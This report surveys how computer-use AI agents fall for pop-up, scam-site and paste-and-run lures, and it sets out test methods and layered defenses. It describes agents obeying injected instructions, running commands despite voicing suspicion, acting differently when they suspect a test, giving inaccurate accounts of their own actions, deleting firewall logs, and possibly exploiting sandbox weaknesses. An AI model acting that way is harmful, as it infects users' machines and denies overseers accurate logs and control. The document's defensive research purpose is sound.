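In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested agents built on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whenever the screen had room, they added a pop-up that told the agent where to click. In 50 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 92.7% of the steps where one appeared. In 72 web tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark, they did so in 73.1%.

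These figures are shares of steps, so 92.7% is not the share of attacks that would have infected a computer. Clicking a pop-up had no effect, and the agent could meet another at the next step and click again. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess this from the screen, the rate fell from 93% to 54% for GPT-4 Turbo working from desktop screenshots, and from 62% to 8% for GPT-4o in the web tasks.

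An attacker who posts a public lure page also doesn't know what task each visitor is doing, but attackers don't always need to know. In the same desktop test, GPT-4 Turbo still clicked on a generic virus warning 90% of the time.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out can cause harm. In 50 of them, the agent encounters a misleading pop-up that fits its current task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the pop-up in 94% of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 44%. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed even once, so the rates for a single run are probably lower. Another 32 tasks involve deploying malware, but the harm in those comes from the task itself, not from a lure.

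Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on pages from another benchmark, VPI-Bench. The agents fell for a pop-up in 1 of 30 runs, but when the malicious instructions were in an email or chat message, they began to follow them in 5 of 20 runs.

Saban compares the 1 in 30 rate with the 86% average from the pop-up study. The comparison is rough, because the pop-ups were different and Saban counted whole runs while Zhang and colleagues counted steps. But the gap is so large that the newer models have probably improved a lot against this kind of pop-up.

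### Downloads, scams and commands

A paste-and-run attack requires more than a click. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that went somewhat further. Their pretexts included fake identity checks, and their goals included getting the agent to download a malicious file. Across five frameworks (the software that connects a model to a browser), all running GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. None of the attacker's goals required the agent to run a command. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so today's models would probably resist more of these attacks.

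The best evidence on current models is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026). It tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites. The models were given ordinary requests to carry out on these sites, such as buying a product or booking a rental. The scam succeeded in 11% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model.

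The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. For fake alerts and malicious downloads, the category closest to a verification lure, the rate was 8%. That rate comes from only 18 websites, and the study doesn't appear to include any lure that asks the agent to paste a command.

Saban's tests of coding agents do include running commands. The agent loaded an instruction file, of the kind developers share, that mixed harmful steps with ordinary ones. The most effective file against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in all 40 attempts, and the most effective one against GPT-5.4 worked in 79 of 100. Yet both models resisted every handwritten attack in Saban's main browser test. A fake installation guide is more like these files than like a pop-up, so an agent that does well on web pages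 could still fall for a fake guide.

Coding isn't always the weaker area, though. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Results depend heavily on the choice of attacks.

### Setting up a test

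An organization can test its agent on a virtual machine that it resets after every run, with invented files and accounts and no connection to its real network. The stand-in command has to look like a download from an unknown site, because an agent that read a plainly harmless command would have a good reason to run it. The test network can serve a small program that only records that it has started.

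Software should score each run from the machine's logs, because an agent's account of what it did may be wrong. *SIR* (2026), which tests agents that work across web pages and the operating system, uses a program as the judge for this reason. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's command while still pursuing the user's task. A lure test should not require the agent to keep pursuing the task, because malware does damage whether or not the agent finishes it.

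The logs should also show whether the command finished. In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of AI coding editors, two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out everything the attacker intended. Logging the clipboard is useful too, because an agent may paste something different from what it saw on the page. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for attacking agents automatically, has a separate category for attacks in which hidden content accompanies visible data.

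A test should include some lures that leave the agent a safe way to finish its task and some that don't. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the first kind. The agent can ignore a fake dialog and continue in the real program underneath. When a page contains only the lure, the agent has to give up and tell the user, which may be harder for a model trained to complete tasks.

The test also needs harmless pages, including real CAPTCHAs, cookie notices and installation guides. Otherwise, an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score. ScamWorld has 53 legitimate websites for this purpose, and the six models it tested completed between 94% and 100% of the tasks on them.

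The developer's rules determine what counts as success on a real CAPTCHA. An agent that must hand every CAPTCHA back to the user should stop at both real and fake ones, so stopping doesn't show that it can recognize a lure. ScamWorld had a similar problem, since in 817 of the 1,700 runs where an agent avoided the scam and warned the user, it had stopped before the decisive evidence was on the screen.

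Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about being tested in 70% of its ScamWorld runs. Excluding every run in which a model mentioned an evaluation changed each model's results by at most eight percentage points. This is reassuring on average, but a change of that size could still matter for an agent that rarely fails.

### Counting each stage separately

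Suppose an organization tries ten lure pages, runs its agent on each of them 20 times and gets these results, which are invented:

| What the agent did | Runs out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed suspicion at some point | 130 | 65% |
| Clicked the fake box | 150 | 75% |
| Opened a terminal | 40 | 20% |
| Ran the stand-in command | 12 | 6% |
| Expressed suspicion and still ran the command | 5 | 2.5% |

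The same results could be reported as the lures fooling the agent 75% of the time or 6% of the time. The 6% figure matters most for malware, but the other rows help the developer decide what to fix. In most runs where the agent clicked, it went no further, and it ran the command in fewer than a third of the runs where it opened a terminal. A gate on opening a terminal would have interrupted all 12 failures.

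Testers should count suspicion separately because agents don't always act on it. In ScamWorld, agents had mentioned a specific risk in 45% of the runs where they went ahead with the scam. When asked directly whether a website was a scam, they correctly identified 95% of the websites that had deceived them. Asking an agent what it thinks of a lure page therefore can't replace giving it a task there. The logs should include the model's reasoning where possible, since agents often left their concerns out of the messages they wrote during the task.

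The organization should repeat the test after every model update. Saban cites Anthropic's figures for one browser test, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. Changes to the software around the model can also affect the result. Ding and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 failed 73.0% of their tasks when it worked alone and 92.7% when it was part of a system that divides the work among several agents. They attribute the higher failure rate to dividing the work, which can hide the harmful purpose from the agent that carries out each part.

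Comparing results over time requires keeping the original pages and logs. Saban looked at six earlier studies and found that nobody could fully reproduce four of them, because the companies had retired the models and the researchers hadn't released the exact attacks.

### The risk from repeated exposure

The earlier example of a company whose agents encounter 1,000 lures in a year relied on a general formula. If p is the chance that an agent runs the command from one lure, it resists that lure with probability 1 − p, and it resists n lures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it fails at least once is therefore

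1 − (1 − p)^n

With the 6% from the invented test and ten lures, this is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every exposure and that the exposures are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. Both assumptions can easily be wrong. Suppose that all 12 failures in the test came from a single lure, which worked in 12 of its 20 runs, and that the other nine lures never work. The average is still 6%, but the risk from ten exposures now depends on which lures the agent meets:

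| Ten exposures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| A lure picked at random each time | 46% |
| Each of the ten lures once | 60% |
| One lure picked at random, then met ten times | 10% |
| The lure that works, met ten times | More than 99.9% |

In the third row, the agent will probably meet a lure that never works, but if it is unlucky, it will run the command about six times. We should expect the fourth row when attackers test their lures before using them.

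In ScamWorld, failures were concentrated on a minority of the websites. Of the 363 scam websites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all of them. The hardest fifth accounted for 67% of the deceptions.

We can also compare the formula with tests that report rates for both single and repeated exposures. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a benchmark by Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last row is from the pop-up study, in which Zhang and colleagues repeated a warning to GPT-4 Turbo at every step.

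| Model | Rate for one exposure | Exposures | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.9% | Up to 15 | Up to 60% | 32% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten exposures but much too high for 100 or more, probably because some scenarios break quickly while others are very hard to break even with many attempts. The estimate can also be too low if an attacker learns from each failure, which raises p.

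The same reasoning applies to the results of Ding and colleagues, who counted a task as failed if any of three runs failed. By that measure, Opus 4.5 had a 44% failure rate on pop-ups. If the three runs were independent and every task equally difficult, the failure rate for a single run would be about 18%. If each task either always failed or never did, the single-run rate would also be 44%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between.

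Some risk remains even when an agent passes every test run. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the main browser test, which had 140 runs, but Saban calculates that the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. At that rate, an agent that met 100 lures would have about a 93% chance of falling for at least one.

By the same calculation, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take nearly 370 runs without a failure. This again assumes that the runs are independent, so we would learn much less from 370 runs on the same few pages than from 370 runs on different ones. Once an organization has repeated each lure often enough to see whether the lure works sometimes or always, it will usually learn more by adding new lures than by repeating the old ones.

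## Choosing defenses where people and agents share machines

A test shows how often an agent runs a lure's command when its own judgment is the only defense. A computer in everyday use has other defenses, but most were designed for people. Whether one also covers an agent's mistake depends on what triggers it. A check on copied text runs only when something copies text, and a warning helps only if someone reads it.

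### Which defenses carry over

The table lists what each defense relies on and whether an agent's activity supplies it. In the last column, "documented" means the maker's description settles the question, "tested" means someone has published measurements, and "inferred" means the answer follows from how the defense works, but nobody seems to have published a check.

| Defense | What it relies on | Does an agent's activity supply it? | Basis |
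|---|---|---|---|
| Browser check on copied text | A web page copying text to the clipboard | Yes, if the agent clicks the page's button in that browser. No, if it writes out the command itself | Inferred |
| Defender's clipboard monitor | A command from a web page reaching the clipboard | Yes, if the agent copies. No, if it writes out the command itself | Inferred |
| Apple's paste warning | A paste into Terminal, and someone who reads the dialog | Rarely, because computers with agents often fail Apple's conditions | Conditions documented, agents' reactions untested |
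| Apple's pasteboard command blocking | A paste into any terminal program | Yes, if the agent pastes. No, with a direct shell tool | Inferred |
| AppleScript scanning | A script starting | Yes | Documented |
| Disabling the Run dialog | Someone opening the dialog | Only if the agent uses the dialog | Inferred |
| Application control | A program starting | Yes | Inferred |
| Endpoint detection | Records of processes and command lines | Yes, but mixed with the person's own | Inferred |
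| Awareness training | A person's habits | No | Tested on people, with phishing emails |
| Confirmation gate | The agent stopping, and a person reading | Yes | Tested with dangerous commands |
| Injection classifier | Access to what the agent reads or proposes | Yes | Tested on prompt injection, not on verification lures |
| Instruction hierarchy training | A disposition the model learned | Yes | Tested on prompt injection, not on verification lures |
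| Separate account or container | A boundary that the operating system enforces | Yes | Documented, with no published test against lures |

Defenses that act when a program or script starts carry over best from people to agents, because almost any harmful command has to start one, whoever runs it. Checks on copying and pasting carry over less well, because people nearly always paste the command, while agents often run it without pasting.

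The agent's developer partly chooses that route. An agent that works through the screen gets more of the protection built for people, while one with a direct shell tool loses most of that protection but issues commands that are easier to review. Many verification lures leave the command only on the clipboard, so an agent that can't read the clipboard would have nothing to run. A developer who gives an agent a shell tool therefore has a good reason to withhold clipboard access.

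Cybersecurity agencies from five countries also warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that governance mechanisms for people do not always work for agents. Anyone running the lure test from the previous section could settle many of the "inferred" rows with little extra work by leaving every defense on and recording which ones trigger.

### A developer's Mac with an agent on it

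Suppose a developer has a Mac with Xcode installed and uses a coding agent that can browse the web and has a direct shell tool. The developer and the agent each look up the same error message, and both land on a lure posing as an installation guide.

If the developer clicks the copy button, the browser may block the copy or show a warning. If it does neither, the developer pastes the command into Terminal. No paste warning appears, because Apple exempts computers with Xcode. XProtect then follows the processes the command starts, and endpoint detection records them if the developer's employer has installed it.

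The agent reads the command on the page and passes it to the shell tool without copying or pasting, so it doesn't trigger the browser check or pasteboard command blocking. Endpoint detection still records the processes, and XProtect still scans any AppleScript that the command runs. These are the only two defenses on the developer's list that also cover the agent, and both act after the command has started.

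The agent's own defenses include its training and perhaps a confirmation gate. But the gate depends on the judgment of the developer, who was looking for a fix to the same error and may find the page just as convincing.

A separate user account for the agent probably wouldn't bring the paste warning back, because Apple checks the whole system for developer tools. BlockBlock could warn the developer instead, but it wouldn't cover commands the agent runs through its shell tool. For the agent, limiting what a command can reach makes more sense.

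### Giving the agent its own account

Microsoft has published more than Apple about separating an agent from the person whose computer it uses. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Execution Containers. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a company blog post from October, announced the system's general release. The agent can't change the list, so a lure that fools the model doesn't give it more access.

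Windows offers several degrees of separation. The last column of this table is an inference from Microsoft's descriptions.

| Where the agent runs | What it shares with the developer | What a malicious command could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's session, with no container | Account, desktop, clipboard and files | Whatever the developer can reach |
| The developer's session, in a process container | Desktop, and the files on the list | The files and network addresses on the list |
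| Its own Windows session | The computer, and any folders the developer shares | Those folders, and programs installed for everyone |
| A cloud PC | Nothing on the developer's computer | Data and logins on the cloud PC |

Microsoft recommends process containers for coding agents, which have to respond quickly, and GitHub's command-line agent already uses them. In the worked case, a process container on Windows would probably stop the attack at the download, because the attacker's server would not be on the list of allowed servers.

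A separate session suits an agent that works alongside the developer for hours. The session has its own account, desktop and clipboard, so the developer can't accidentally paste a command that the agent copied. However, Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, which rules out agents that need a screen, at least until Microsoft adds support for interactive desktops.

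An older preview does give agents a desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, a separate session with its own account, and lists malware installation as a possible result when an agent reads malicious content. The workspace limits an agent's access to the user's files, but the agent can request access to six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. In newer preview versions, Windows asks for consent by default, and the user can choose "Allow Always" for each agent. A user who keeps tax returns in Documents and grants access to that folder would expose them to any program the agent was tricked into running.

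Read access needs as much thought as write access. *Microsoft Execution Containers* describes an agent that updates a website and may read the production server's settings but not change them. This prevents an overeager agent from breaking the site. But a malicious command in the same container could also read those settings, which may include passwords, and only the network limits would keep it from sending them out. Embrace The Red similarly notes that isolated computers may still hold access keys or source code.

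The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI security on August 20, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC suggests having a proxy (a program that relays the agent's network requests) add credentials to outgoing requests. The agent can then use a service without holding the key, and malware in its sandbox would find no key to steal. The malware might still be able to send requests through the proxy, so the agent's permissions on that service also have to be narrow.

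The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox. It describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the AI model running locally. A coding agent can't easily work at the strictest level because it needs to download packages. For such cases, the NCSC suggests a list of approved destinations, or a proxy that requires a person's approval for anything else. If most of the agent's downloads come from a few package sites, those approval requests should be rare enough for the developer to read.

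The joint guidance from the six agencies is stricter, recommending agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That standard probably rules out an agent that can read a production server's settings, although Microsoft built its containers to support this kind of work.

Containers can also fail. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandboxes, and malware that an agent runs might too. Microsoft plans to add small virtual machines, which put a stronger barrier between the agent and the rest of the computer. For now, a company that wants such a barrier can use a cloud PC, which it can discard after an infection.

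### Telling the agent's commands from the developer's

Endpoint detection works partly by noticing what is unusual for a particular user. A coding agent makes that harder because it starts command-line tools all day. If a developer launches 500 processes a day and an agent on the same computer launches 5,000, a rule that wrongly flags one harmless process in 1,000 would produce more than five false alarms a day, compared with about one every two days for the developer alone. An analyst might reasonably switch the rule off for that computer, and the developer would lose its protection too.

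The process record sometimes shows whether the agent or the developer ran a command. Commands run through the agent's shell tool usually have the agent's program as an ancestor process. But if the agent types into a terminal window, the record looks much the same as when the developer types there.

A separate account for the agent solves most of this, because Windows attributes everything in the agent's session to the agent's identity. For agents that stay in the developer's session, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says Windows can tag their processes and access tokens. The security team can then apply different rules to the agent and the developer. It might flag any attempt by the agent to read the browser's saved passwords, which a coding agent has no reason to open, and apply the stricter rule about unusual commands only to the developer.

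Companies can't yet manage all of this centrally. In October, Microsoft said that Entra, its cloud service for managing accounts, would "soon" help distinguish agents' activity from users'. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that policies for controlling the containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company computers, were also still to come.

The security team may also not know about every agent. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview feature in which Intune looks for agents on company computers. If it finds one that the company hasn't approved, it marks the computer as noncompliant, and the computer loses access to company data. This is a heavy penalty for a developer who was trying out a new tool, but it does alert the security team to the agent.

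Logs are only useful if the agent can't alter them. The six agencies advise keeping agents in environments without write access to logs. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A lure's command would also run with the agent's permissions, so it could delete whatever the agent can delete.

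A label that identifies the agent doesn't show whether anyone wanted the action. The agencies warn that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the audit log can look legitimate and delay detection. The NCSC therefore advises keeping the agent's transcripts along with network and access logs. An investigator can then see, for example, that an agent assigned to fix a bug downloaded a program just after reading an unfamiliar page.

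The NCSC also recommends that organizations be able to halt an agent immediately and cut off network access quickly. Stopping the model may not be enough after a paste-and-run attack, because the malware can keep running without it.

### Training people and training models

Awareness training is the usual way to prepare people for these attacks, but large field studies of phishing training have found small benefits or none. The most detailed is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. In 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, using ten different emails. It randomly assigned each employee to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. People in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. The others who clicked saw a training page, which was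 either static or interactive and either generic or adapted to the email they had fallen for.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. With the ten emails weighted equally, the rate was about 13.8% in the control group and 12% in the training groups. In a statistical model that adjusts for other differences, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. In the control group, 1.6% clicked in an email about an Outlook password and 31% in one about vacation policy. The mandatory yearly security course made no detectable difference.

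More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later. They may already have been more careful, though Ho and colleagues note that employees who completed a static session showed no such improvement.

They also summarize a study by Lain and colleagues, which followed 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months. Employees who received training clicked more often than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning of consequences for future failures, so perhaps most of the benefit comes from the reminder.

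None of the ten emails in the UC San Diego study asked anyone to run a command, so the results may not apply to paste-and-run lures. Training might work better against verification lures. Spotting a phishing email takes judgment, because real companies also send links, but verification lures can be recognized by the simple rule that no genuine CAPTCHA asks anyone to run a command. An employee could read that rule in the seven seconds that the typical visitor spent on the generic static page. No trial of such a lesson seems to have been published, though one would be fairly cheap to run.

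Training a model avoids the problem of people closing the training page after a few seconds. A developer can train the model on thousands of attacks, measure the result before release, and give the new version to every user at once. The model also keeps what it learned between updates, whereas some of the earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that people's gains had disappeared after one to five months. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured improvements far larger than the 1.7 points from training people, although new attacks can undo part of them.

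The NCSC is skeptical of relying on training models to separate instructions from data. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that such training adds a distinction the technology doesn't inherently make, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special access that someone tricks into using that access on their behalf. An employee with a terminal also fits this description fairly well, which is a reason to limit what both employees and agents can access.

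A model's failures are also more concentrated than people's. In the UC San Diego study, more than 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months. If each employee had an independent 12% chance of clicking each month, the figure would be about 64% (1 − 0.88^8). The two figures are close enough to suggest that the clicks were spread widely rather than coming mainly from a small group of careless employees. Ho and colleagues also found that avoiding one email did little to predict whether someone would avoid the next.

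Suppose 1,000 employees and 1,000 copies of one agent all meet the same new lure, and the average chance of falling for it is 2% in both groups. If the employees fail independently, probably between 10 and 30 of them will run the command. If the lure works either on every copy of the agent or on none, there is a 98% chance of no infections and a 2% chance of 1,000. The average is 20 infections in both cases, but a security team that could clean up 20 computers in a day might need weeks for 1,000.

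Variety among people also helps because some of the 980 employees who didn't fall for the lure may report it, and the company can then warn the others. If an agent declines a lure and moves on to another website without reporting it, the company gets no warning. Developers could change this by having agents report suspected lures to the security team, which could then block the address for everyone.

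### What people could borrow from agents

Some of the defenses built for agents might work for people. The six agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. A company could similarly require employees to get a second opinion before running a command. An accountant, for example, would send the command to the help desk, where a technician who hadn't gone through the lure's steps would review it.

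Developers would find this intolerable, but it could suit people who almost never run commands. In the earlier example of 1,500 employees who rarely use the Run dialog, the help desk would get about 11 requests a month, and a technician could read each one carefully. Like an agent's confirmation prompt, the request should include the exact command and the page it came from.

Reviewing an action against its purpose is harder to transfer from agents to people. An agent's reviewer has the user's request in writing, but nothing records why an employee opened a terminal, so software would have to ask. Someone who believes a verification lure would probably answer that they were proving they were human, and a model could reply that no such check requires running a command. This is untested, and some employees would resent having to explain themselves. Sending their commands to a model would raise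 the same privacy concern as Chrome's check.

Isolation transfers least well from agents to people. A developer could try an unfamiliar installation guide in Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, and lose nothing if the guide was a lure. But the developer has to choose to do this each time, and won't see the need if they trust the page. A company can keep an agent in a container permanently, but few employees could do all their work in one.

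### When extra layers help

The agencies advise against relying on a single defense and recommend several overlapping ones. If two layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

m₁ × m₂

only if their failures are independent. Otherwise, m₂ has to be the second layer's miss rate on the attacks that got past the first, which may be much higher than its usual one.

A browser's check on copied text and Apple's pasteboard command blocking both work best on attacks that resemble known ones, so they tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose that half of all malicious commands are familiar, and that each defense misses 10% of the familiar commands and 90% of the new ones, or 50% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 1% of the familiar commands and 81% of the new ones get past both defenses, or 41% overall. If their misses were independent across all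 commands, only 25% would.

Apple writes that its three protections operate independently, which seems to mean that each one works without the others. Their failures aren't necessarily independent, because new malware could get past both pasteboard command blocking and AppleScript scanning, which both look for signs of known malware.

This table uses invented miss rates for defenses on the developer's Mac. The rates assume that the developer or the agent has already decided to run the command. A rate of 100% means that the defense doesn't apply.

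| Layer | Developer pastes the command | Agent uses its shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| Browser check on copied text | 50% | 100% |
| Apple's paste warning | 100% | 100% |
| Pasteboard command blocking | 50% | 100% |
| Endpoint detection | 40% | 40% |
| Network limits on the agent's sandbox | 100% | 20% |
| All five, if failures are independent | 10% | 8% |
| All five, if two of them share a weakness | 16% | 8% |

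Only three of the computer's five layers of defense apply to the developer, and only two apply to the agent. Without the network limits, 40% of the agent's commands would get through. Limiting the agent's network access is more useful here than adding another check on copying or pasting, which would not protect the agent and might duplicate a defense the developer already has.

Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the attack. On Windows, the clipboard monitor and endpoint detection may both be parts of Defender, so a computer loses both if Defender stops working. In November, Microsoft announced a dashboard that shows which of a company's computers have missing, silent or outdated protection. Awareness training and a confirmation gate both depend on the developer's judgment. A developer who trusts a page would probably run its command and approve the agent's request to run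 it.

A different AI model is a more independent check than a second copy of the same one, but how much more is uncertain. In the ScamWorld tests, 177 websites deceived at least one of the six models, and on 164 of those at least one other model avoided the scam. This is encouraging for a company that has one model review another's actions, but it doesn't show that any particular reviewer would avoid the scams that deceive the first model. The company can test this by collecting the lures that deceive the first model and trying only those on the second.
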